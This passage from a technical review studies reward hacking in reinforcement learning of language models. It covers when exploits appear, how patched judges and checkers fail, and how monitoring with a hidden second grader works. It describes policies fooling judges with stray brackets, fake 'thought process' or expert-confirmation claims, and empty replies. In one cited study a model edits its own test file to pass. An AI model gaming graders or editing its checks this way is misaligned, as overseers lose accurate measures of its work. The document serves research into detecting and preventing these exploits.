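Rarer words took longer, but not in proportion to their rarity. "Midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" but took only seven more steps. Compounding growth would explain this, because if a word's frequency doubles every few steps, a word that starts at half the frequency needs only a few more steps. If growth does compound, a pattern seen once in 10,000 responses could take off much sooner than the table of extrapolations suggests.

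The result for "Tuesday" suggests the opposite, since it was half as common as "copper" and took more than twice as long. For very rare words, much of that time may pass before the first few rewards. The starting frequencies are also uncertain. They all match counts out of 640 stories, and if that was the sample, the figure for "Tuesday" comes from a single story.

Compounding growth would also explain why a late exploit looks abrupt on a reward curve even though the same process has been under way from the start. In related runs where the bonus word was "silver", the word's frequency stayed near zero and then climbed to about half of responses in roughly 20 steps.

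Factors other than starting frequency also affect when an exploit appears, as the varied onsets in the runs by Deng and colleagues showed. Lyu and colleagues found a cleaner relationship between starting frequency and timing partly because they held so many other factors fixed.

### Why exploits appeared only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of problems: hard ones, each of which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and easy ones, each of which it had solved five to seven times. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in difficulty, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and no pair showed the reverse. On easy problems, even patterns with an exposure of up to 9.4 did not spread.

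The size of the advantage is part of the reason. In a group of eight, a passing response gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7(1-q)/(8q)}$, where $q$ is the share of responses that pass. This falls from 1.62 when two pass to 0.72 when five do. Early in the runs, the exploitable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones, so a passing response to a hard problem got about 2.6 times the advantage of one to an easy problem.

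A smaller advantage would only slow an exploit down, however. The judges also rejected the patterns some of the time, and each rejection pushed the policy away from them. Averaged over acceptances and rejections, the advantage is proportional to

$$\frac{a-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

which is positive only if the judge accepts the pattern more often than it accepts an average response. Take a judge that accepts "{" 63% of the time. On hard problems, where it accepts about 21% of all responses, the expression comes to about 1.03. On easy problems, where it accepts about 64%, it is slightly below zero. The bracket still collects plenty of rewards on easy problems, but writing it is no better than attempting the problem.

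Easy problems would probably give less protection with a rule-based checker. A program that accepts a pattern usually accepts it every time, at least on the problems where the gap applies. In that case $a=1$, and the expression is positive whenever any other response fails, so the exploit would still become more common, only more slowly.

Prime Intellect found a different relationship between task difficulty and how fast an exploit spread. The word "silver" spread fastest, in 38 steps, when the writing task was almost impossible. It took 47 and 51 steps when the task was trivial, and 58 and 77 when the model could gradually improve at it. Trivial tasks didn't prevent the exploit because the program added the bonus for "silver" to the task score, so a story with full marks could still score higher by including the word. An answer checker instead gives the same reward of 1 for a correct answer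 or an exploit, so a policy that already answers correctly can't increase its reward by exploiting the checker.

Problem difficulty could therefore delay an exploit in an ordinary mathematics run. Many developers start with easy problems and move to harder ones. Deng and colleagues found that this order led to earlier exploits than many alternatives on their programming tasks. They suggest that correct responses become scarce once the hard problems arrive, so the exploit has fewer of them to compete with. If so, an exploit that stayed rare for hundreds of steps could spread quickly soon after the problems get harder, even if the checker stays the same.

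### How a second exploit replaces the first

Exposure measured before training predicts only the first exploit. In six of the runs by Lyu and colleagues, another pattern became common later, and each time the judge accepted that pattern more often than the first.

Run A in the table of paired patterns is an example. At the start, the judge accepted about 21% of all responses, and it accepted those with "{" or "Thought process:" much more often. The bracket was nearly four times as common, so it was rewarded sooner and took off at step 40. As it filled the groups, the average acceptance rate rose towards the bracket's own rate of 69%, and the bracket lost its advantage. "Thought process:" was still above average, at 86%. It took off at step 50 and had replaced the bracket by the end of the run. In a repeat with another seed, "Thought process:" took off 130 steps after the bracket.

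The policy must also still be producing the second pattern when that pattern would gain an advantage over the first. In one run, the judge was more likely to accept claims about theorems than the first exploit, but the policy had stopped making those claims by the time they would have had the advantage, and the first exploit persisted.

A developer who had studied only the first exploit would not know all of the judge's weaknesses and could leave some unpatched. Lyu and colleagues also ran tests in which a rule blocked one pattern from the start.

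If two gaps in a rule-based answer checker both worked every time, exploiting either would earn the same reward, so training would not favor one over the other. One exploit would be more likely to replace the other if it worked on more problems. For example, a policy that rounded large answers would earn nothing extra on problems with small answers, so a trick that worked on both could earn more reward.

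### When correct answers start to decline

An exploit can spread for some time while the policy keeps getting better at mathematics. The analysis in *Rate or Fate?* can't show this because it treats all wrong answers as one group. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, separate the accepted wrong answers from the rejected ones. If the checker accepts a share $P$ of all responses and a share $h$ of those are wrong, the share of correct responses is

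$$P(1-h)$$

assuming that the checker never rejects a correct answer. Suppose that the checker accepts 70% of responses and that 30% of these are wrong, so 49% of all responses are correct. If acceptance rises to 80% and the wrong share stays at 30%, correctness rises to 56%. If the wrong share rises to 40%, correctness falls to 48%. The training reward is 80% in both cases.

Moya and colleagues simulated this with a small mathematical policy that chose among fixed responses. The checker accepted two-thirds of the responses at the start, and the researchers varied the share of accepted responses that were wrong.

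| Wrong share of accepted responses at the start | What happened to correctness |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | Fell from the beginning |
| 30% | Rose at first, then fell |
| 10% | Kept rising for the whole simulation |

The training reward rose in all three cases, and a small neural network gave the same pattern. In the simulation that started at 30%, reward and correctness rose together before separating, as they do in a late exploit. With the starting share still at 30%, changing the characteristics of the rejected responses could make correctness fall almost immediately or rise throughout. What the policy learns from one response carries over to similar ones, so correctness also depends on how closely the accepted errors resemble correct answers.

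They then tried a real language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with a rule-based checker that had a deliberate loophole. Each problem gave six digits and a table for replacing each digit with a pair. For example, if 1 becomes 12 and 2 becomes 21, then 112122 becomes 121221122121. The checker tested only the last pair. Every prompt included a hint with the correct last pair and a mistake somewhere before it, so copying the hint earned the full reward.

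After fine-tuning on a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers, the model gave correct answers 30.5% of the time and wrong answers that the checker accepted 39.1% of the time. After 20 rounds of GRPO with 16 responses each, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. With a second mixture, the share of correct answers fell similarly, from 31.2% to 0.5%.

This collapse took only 320 responses, which is very early for an exploit. High exposure would explain the speed, since the model was earning about six undeserved rewards per round at the start. However, the two language-model runs don't test the pattern in the table, because more than half of the accepted answers were wrong in both starting models. Moya and colleagues also caution that the mixtures changed other things besides the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

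They also prove that a developer can't in general find the turning point from the training record alone, because the record would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. Some independent checks are necessary, but in this task a small number helped a lot. Fully checking a random quarter of the accepted answers, about 72 per run, and using the results to correct the updates produced a model that was right 95.2% of the time.

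### Exploit examples in the fine-tuning data

Many developers fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, which can change how often the model produces a pattern. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test or changing the target. The test is a rule, but this loophole differs from a gap in an answer checker because the model can edit the checker itself. The researchers deliberately left the files editable to imitate real programming systems.

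Two of eight models learned to exploit the loophole without any fine-tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating, usually after o4-mini had failed to find an answer. The fine-tuned models almost never cheated at the start of reinforcement learning, but the susceptible ones learned to cheat within about 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96% of its responses.

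When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the run with this model, it hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. This is strong evidence that the examples caused the cheating. In a separate test with 2,000 fine-tuning examples, smaller models began exploiting the loophole later when 5% of the examples contained cheating than when 10% or 20% did.

The timing roughly matches the exposure formula. The runs appear to have used 256 responses per step. If a fine-tuned policy cheated in 1.2% of them and always succeeded, it would earn about three undeserved rewards per step, and the formula predicts that the exploit would start near step 89. This is only a plausibility check, because the paper doesn't give an exact starting rate and the formula comes from work on judges, not rule-based checkers.

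Exposure to examples can't explain everything either, since Llama-3.1-8B saw the same ones and never learned to cheat. The examples also influenced which exploit emerged. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned without examples, changed the target to a number it could reach.

AReaL's grader has gaps, so Khalifa and colleagues go too far in saying that ordinary answer matching in mathematics offers no natural loophole, though nobody has reported a policy exploiting those gaps. The route through fine-tuning could apply to mathematics as well. If a developer uses a faulty answer checker to select the fine-tuning examples, those examples will include wrong answers that exploit its gaps. The policy would then already produce the pattern when reinforcement learning starts, and the exploit could appear after a hundred steps instead of thousands.

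### Applying the account to answer checkers

None of these experiments involved a natural gap in a rule-based mathematics answer checker.

| Experiment | Source of the reward | Gap | Why the policy produced the pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyu and colleagues | Language-model judges | Natural | Fine-tuning examples |
| Prime Intellect | A rule that looks for a word | Planted | Its ordinary writing |
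| Moya and colleagues | A rule that compares the last pair of digits | Planted | Fine-tuning examples and a hint |
| Khalifa and colleagues | A test file that the policy can edit | Planted | Mostly fine-tuning examples |

A policy must produce a pattern before training can reinforce it, whatever kind of grader is used. The figure of 234 to 804 rewards may well depend on the kind of grader.

The waiting-time calculation carries over only if the rewards also reinforce the same habit. A lone bracket is the same answer on every problem, so each reward for it adds to the last. Other errors, like those in the unit tests that Zhang studied, are tied to individual tasks. Adding them together as if they all rewarded one habit would predict an exploit that never appears.

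The pattern must also earn more reward than whatever the policy would have written instead. AReaL's grader, for example, accepts an interval with the right endpoints but the wrong bracket. If 0.1% of the reference answers were intervals and a policy made this error on one in ten of those problems, it would produce an accepted error once in 10,000 responses, as in the waiting-time example. But the correct bracket earns the same reward, so training would neither correct this error nor make it more common. A pattern's effect also depends on the quality of the responses it tends to appear in, as Egashira and colleagues showed with their trigger words.

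A developer could estimate exposure before a run by sampling the starting policy and rechecking the accepted answers with a more trustworthy grader. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples for each version of the policy and set of problems. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its true rate is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. At 256 responses per step, such a pattern would earn at most 0.19 rewards per step, too few to matter in a 300-step run. At 8,192 responses per step, it could earn as many as six, more than any pattern in the table of paired runs. Ruling out an exposure as low as the estimate for the lone bracket would take about 39,000 samples, nearly as many as five training steps of 8,192 responses.

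## What happens after a gap is closed

Patching a checker removes one way to earn undeserved reward, and the policy then trains against whatever gaps remain. No published experiment follows a policy through such a patch on a rule-based mathematics checker. The two most direct tests concern judges. In one, blocking an exploit delayed the next by only 10 or 20 steps, but in the other, retraining the judge prevented every collapse. A third study, of tests for computer programs, found that closing the gaps hardly changed what the policy learned.

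### Blocking one pattern

Lyu and colleagues repeated four of their runs on hard problems, adding a rule that rejected every response fitting a chosen pattern. The same judge graded all other responses, and the seed and starting policy were also unchanged. The judges' gaps occurred naturally, but the policy had learned the patterns through fine-tuning.

The policy learned to exploit the judge in all four runs. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy then exploited another pattern, 10 steps later than the original exploit in one run and 20 steps later in the other. In the remaining two runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most readily, but the policy again exploited the pattern it had exploited first in the original run, which was a different one. A developer who had tested only the judge might well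 have chosen this second patch, which would not have stopped the exploit.

The researchers had used each pattern's exposure to predict which pattern the model would exploit in each run and when. They named the right pattern in three of the four runs, where the exploits began at steps 50, 60 and 80, all within the predicted ranges. If they had ranked the patterns by the judge's acceptance rate alone, they would not have named the right pattern in any of the runs.

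In the run where the prediction was wrong, fake system messages had the highest exposure. But the judge accepted them only 30% of the time, compared with 26% for an average response, so writing one was hardly better than attempting the problem. The policy instead learned to claim that an expert analysis had confirmed its answer.

These runs probably understate how well patching works. Fine-tuning had taught the policy so many patterns that it always had another exploit available. The rule also applied from the first step, so the runs simulate closing a gap before training, not patching the checker after a policy has learned the exploit.

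*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies something closer to repeated patching, though in simulated societies rather than mathematics. As models found loopholes in the simulated rules, the researchers added written constraints, for up to 100 rounds. In the drug patent and credit card environments, the exploits kept their underlying structure and changed only enough to comply with the new wording. Many of the constraints had targeted the visible form of the reward but not the mechanism. In the logic puzzles, the renaming check avoids this weakness, which a ban on the name "train0" would have had.

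### Retraining a judge on strings that fool it

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, retrained a judge to close its naturally occurring gaps. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, replied only yes or no. To find the gaps, the researchers had language models propose likely openings of a solution, up to seven tokens long, and kept those that the judge accepted as a complete answer. The word "Okay," passed on its own between 50% and 87% of the time, depending on the dataset.

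They then fine-tuned the judge on 10,000 examples, half of them correct answers and half wrong. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained strings from the search. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with GRPO against each version of the judge for 500 steps, using ten seeds for each of two mathematics datasets. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge rewarded at least 200 wrong responses.

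| Measure | MATH, original judge | MATH, retrained judge | GSM8K, original judge | GSM8K, retrained judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 42 | 665 | 27 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 40 | 86 | 17 |
| Collapsed runs | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of rewarded responses that were correct | 52.5% | 87.9% | 78.6% | 96.7% |

The medians are a better guide than the means because a single GSM8K run produced 5,629 false positives. The patch reduced even the median number of false positives by more than three-quarters.

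Retraining the judge also closed a gap that the researchers had not targeted. Across both datasets, 88% of the original judge's false positives were empty responses. After retraining, false positives of this kind fell from 11,594 to 74, although the researchers had built the retraining examples from other strings. A broad patch can evidently block cases beyond those it was designed to cover.

However, each run produced only 8,000 responses, slightly fewer than Huang and colleagues' policy generated in a single iteration. An exploit that needs millions of responses could not have appeared.

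Unstable training may also have caused some of the collapses. In one MATH run with the original judge, the policy wrote coherent solutions until about step 150 and apparently only empty responses from step 169. If so, it wrote about 5,300 empty responses, and the judge rewarded only about 200 of them. Two of the ten MATH runs with the retrained judge also ended in very short responses, though neither reached 200 false positives.

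Li, Wu and Liu later repeated the search with a new random seed and kept 3,954 strings that had not come up before. They tested these on four retrained versions of three judges. The most robust version accepted at least one new string on 8.75% of problems, and the least robust did so on 31%. The judge from the training runs did so on 10.25%.

Gupta and Joshi give this range as the false-positive rate of the new strings, but a typical string passes less often than that. The judge had almost 4,000 chances to fail on each problem, while a policy makes only a few attempts at it. When the researchers searched the retrained judge's own outputs for exploits, none of 807 attempts succeeded. They didn't retrain the judge a second time, so it is unknown whether each round would leave fewer gaps than the last.

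### Weak program tests that did little harm

Zhang studied natural gaps in rule-based tests for computer programs. The original test suites have about three tests per task and accept some incorrect programs. Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 tasks with either these tests or a stricter set of about 105 per task, which closes most of the gaps in advance.

After 400 steps, the policy trained with the stricter tests was 0.20 points more accurate on unseen tasks, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the benefit. The patch made the training reward more reliable but barely improved what the policy learned.

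Zhang also trained two other models for longer, in new runs of 800 steps, and found no rise in the share of groups where the only programs that passed were wrong. The evidence is good for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, where the experiment would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. It is weak for Llama-3.2-1B, where the experiment would have missed a rise of four points over the whole run about 63% of the time.

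In the most persistent source of these errors, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, so rewarding one did little to make another more likely. The same is probably true of some gaps in mathematics checkers, such as the one involving misplaced parentheses.

### The argument that patching converges

A developer who keeps patching the checker will eventually run out of exploits to fix if three assumptions hold: the policy can reach only a small number of gaps, each patch closes at least one of them and opens none, and the policy's tendencies stay fixed, so that gaps it couldn't reach before a patch remain out of reach afterwards.

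A model in training seems able to reach far fewer gaps than exist. The search by Li, Wu and Liu found hundreds or thousands of strings per judge, but empty responses and text that imitated the opening of a chatbot's reply were the dominant exploits in their 20 runs with the original judge. Another judge, Omni-Judge, accepted many strings from the search, but the small model being trained never wrote them, and training didn't collapse even without a patch. The pattern seems even more likely to hold for rule-based answer checkers, because most of their known gaps require an answer close to the reference.

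It is hard to know when the last reachable gap has been closed, though. General-verifier accepted the strings less often than any other judge did. In every dataset, it accepted one or more of them on fewer than 4% of problems. But when the researchers used it as the reward, all five runs collapsed, and about half of the responses were false positives. If a response broke off before reaching an answer, the judge made one up and approved it. Tests that used only known strings would have made this judge look safe.

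Automated patching has the same limitation. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a system in which one language model attacks a checker for agent tasks and another patches it. The loop ends when the attacks fail, and the researchers call the task "robust against the current hacker", though a better attacker might still succeed. The loop in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) can also end when its budget runs out. Similarly, Xie and colleagues judged their revised puzzle rules by the exploits they had noticed.

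A patch that only adds reasons to reject a response can't open new gaps, because it can't make the checker accept anything new, but retraining a judge can open them because it may change any verdict.

One attempt by Li, Wu and Liu to retrain Omni-Judge failed in this way. They used 50 strings, most of them of two kinds. On the pool that these strings came from, the share of problems where the judge accepted at least one string fell from 99.1% to 0.7%. On strings found with other model families, it rose from 30.4% to 99.9%. Retraining on ten strings that covered all nine kinds brought the second figure down to 4.0%. The researchers trained only one judge per setting, so luck may explain part of the difference, but the result shows why developers need to test a patch on exploits they didn't use to build it.

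Zhang's stricter tests also opened a small gap, because they replaced the original tests instead of adding to them. Of the programs rewarded under the stricter tests, 1.4% would have failed an original test. Requiring programs to pass both sets would have avoided this.

Patches that only make a checker reject more can also reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), in which 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and failed the correct program. That audit therefore counts a repair only if the correct program passes and the exploit fails. The loop with an attacker and a patcher adds a third model that attempts the patched task. When its developers replaced that model with a single known solution to save money, the patcher blocked a legitimate programming function along with the exploits.

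When a patch rejects correct answers, training also reinforces the remaining exploits more strongly, because GRPO gives a passing response a larger advantage when fewer others pass. If such a patch cuts the pass rate from a half to a quarter, the advantage of an exploit that always passes rises from about 1 to 1.73.

The premise that habits stay fixed is the weakest, since training is meant to change them. In two of the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, a second exploit followed the first. Before the second exploit became much more frequent, its pattern was rewarded at 3.1 times the rate implied by its initial exposure in one run and 4.5 times in the other. Both increases were larger than for any first exploit. The later gaps had become easier to reach during the run. Habits can also outlast the gap that rewarded them, as when DeepSeek's prover kept using `apply?` despite Lean's successive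 safeguards.

### How long a patch lasts

The exposure account gives a rough estimate of how much time a patch buys. Suppose an exploit takes off once it has earned about $K$ rewards, and the two most exposed gaps earn $r_1$ and $r_2$ rewards per step at the start, with $r_1$ the larger. Without a patch, the first exploit appears at step $K/r_1$. If the developer closes that gap before training, the next appears at step $K/r_2$. The patch therefore multiplies the wait by

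$$\frac{K/r_2}{K/r_1} = \frac{r_1}{r_2}$$

The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs gives almost the same ratio, with an exponent of 1.03 instead of 1. The following example applies it to a made-up judge with three gaps.

| Gap | Rewards per step at the start | Predicted start of the exploit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most exposed | 4 | Step 68 |
| Next | 0.5 | Step 575 |
| Least exposed | 0.1 | About step 3,000 |

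With no patches, a 300-step run would end in an exploit. If the developer closed the most exposed gap, the same run would show no exploit, and the developer might reasonably conclude that the judge was fixed. But the model would find the next gap in a 1,000-step run, and could find all three in a 4,000-step run, the length of the first stage in NVIDIA's account. A patched judge is safe for a run of $T$ steps only if every remaining gap earns fewer than $K/T$ rewards per step.

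The two short delays in the blocked-pattern runs are consistent with this, because a delay of 10 or 20 steps implies that the next gap had nearly the same exposure as the first. But the lower rows of the table are extrapolations, because their exposures are well below any that led to an exploit in the main runs.

If the developer patches the checker mid-run, the wait for the next exploit is somewhat shorter, because the policy has already collected some rewards from the next gap. In the example, the wait after a patch at step 68 would be about 507 steps. This assumes that the first exploit hasn't yet crowded out the pattern that would use the next gap.

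Changing the model can completely undo the benefit of the patch. If a new policy writes the second pattern ten times as often, $r_2$ rises from 0.5 to 5 and the exploit should begin at about step 54, earlier than the one that prompted the patch. Clean runs with the old model would not predict this, even though the checker is the same. Harder problems or new fine-tuning data could have a similar effect.

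Reports that a repair has lasted should therefore state the length of the run. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes training on a mixture of agent tasks, where a lenient judge did not penalise invalid tool use enough and the reward repeatedly collapsed. The researchers strengthened the checks, shortened the attempts, and gave zero reward for any malformed call. Training then stayed stable from step 170 to step 270. The repairs clearly helped, but 100 steps are too few to rule out another gap that the model encounters a tenth as often as the original.

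### Allowing only whole-number answers

Individual patches take little money or computing time. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated loop that repaired 9 of 11 faulty programming tasks for $3.60. Searching for strings that fool a judge takes 30 to 40 minutes on one A100 GPU for each combination of model and dataset. Having to keep finding new gaps is a larger burden, so it may be better to restrict what the policy can submit.

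*DAPO* (2025), which introduced the training method of the same name, selected or converted mathematics problems so that every answer was an integer, because rules that could parse every kind of formula were hard to write. If the original answer had the form $\frac{a+\sqrt{b}}{c}$, a language model rewrote the question to ask for $a+b+c$. The resulting dataset has about 17,000 problems.

With such a dataset, a checker can accept only a string of digits and compare it exactly with the reference. That would remove most of the gaps known from tests of rule-based checkers, including those in intervals, inequalities, lists of answers and malformed fractions, without anyone having to discover them one by one.

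The integer-only restriction has to apply to what the policy submits, not only to the reference answers. Lyu and colleagues also used problems with whole-number answers, but the policy could still submit a lone "{" to the judge. None of their 14 patterns included a filled answer box, so requiring an integer in a box would have blocked them all. The comparison must also be exact. The checker in Xin's audit that accepts 10,001 for 10,000 would do so even in an integer-only dataset.

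Converting the answers also introduces errors. The correct answer $\frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}$ becomes 10, but so does the wrong answer $\frac{2+\sqrt5}{3}$. A policy that writes the correct value as $\frac{6+\sqrt{20}}{4}$ gets 30 and is marked wrong, unless the question specifies the simplest form. If the language model makes a mistake while rewriting a question, the problem gets a wrong reference answer. These errors are mostly specific to one problem, so they would be hard for a policy to exploit.

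A bigger drawback is that the policy no longer practises problems whose answers don't reduce naturally to one integer, such as matrices, piecewise functions and general formulas. Aggarwal and colleagues found that training on such answers with a capable judge helped considerably. The policy in *DAPO* reached 50% on the 2024 AIME, but every answer in that competition is an integer, so the score can't show how much the restriction hurt performance on other kinds of answer. The paper also doesn't measure how much converting answers to integers helped, because its breakdown of gains by training technique leaves that step out.

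### Keeping a second grader out of the reward

A developer can also leave some gaps open and watch for exploits. Lyu and colleagues did this with a hidden rule-based checker, as Huang and colleagues had done with GPT-4o. The policy gets no reward for fooling such a grader, so training does not directly reinforce doing so. That protection disappears if the developer adds the grader's verdict to the reward.

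Monitoring can take little compute because only a sample of responses needs regrading. If an exploit makes up 1% of responses, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example. In a run with 8,192 responses per step, regrading 300 every ten steps covers about 0.4% of the total. By comparison, Gupta and Joshi report that adding a judge to the reward, after a rule-based checker, lengthened training by 25.7%.

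The second grader will make mistakes too. If it wrongly fails 1% of responses, it will raise about three false alarms in a sample of 300, as many flags as a real exploit in 1% of responses would produce. Someone therefore has to read the flagged responses to see whether they have anything in common. The second grader should also share as little code as possible with the checker it monitors, because any gaps in the shared code will be in both.

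After a monitor detects an exploit, the developer still has to patch the checker and return to an earlier checkpoint. Using an exact grader for the reward on some steps can limit the damage directly, but in the arithmetic experiments, preventing a collapse required using it on half of the steps. Repeated restarts also weaken the monitor, because if a team keeps changing the checker until the second grader raises no more alarms, the remaining exploits will tend to be ones that both graders miss.
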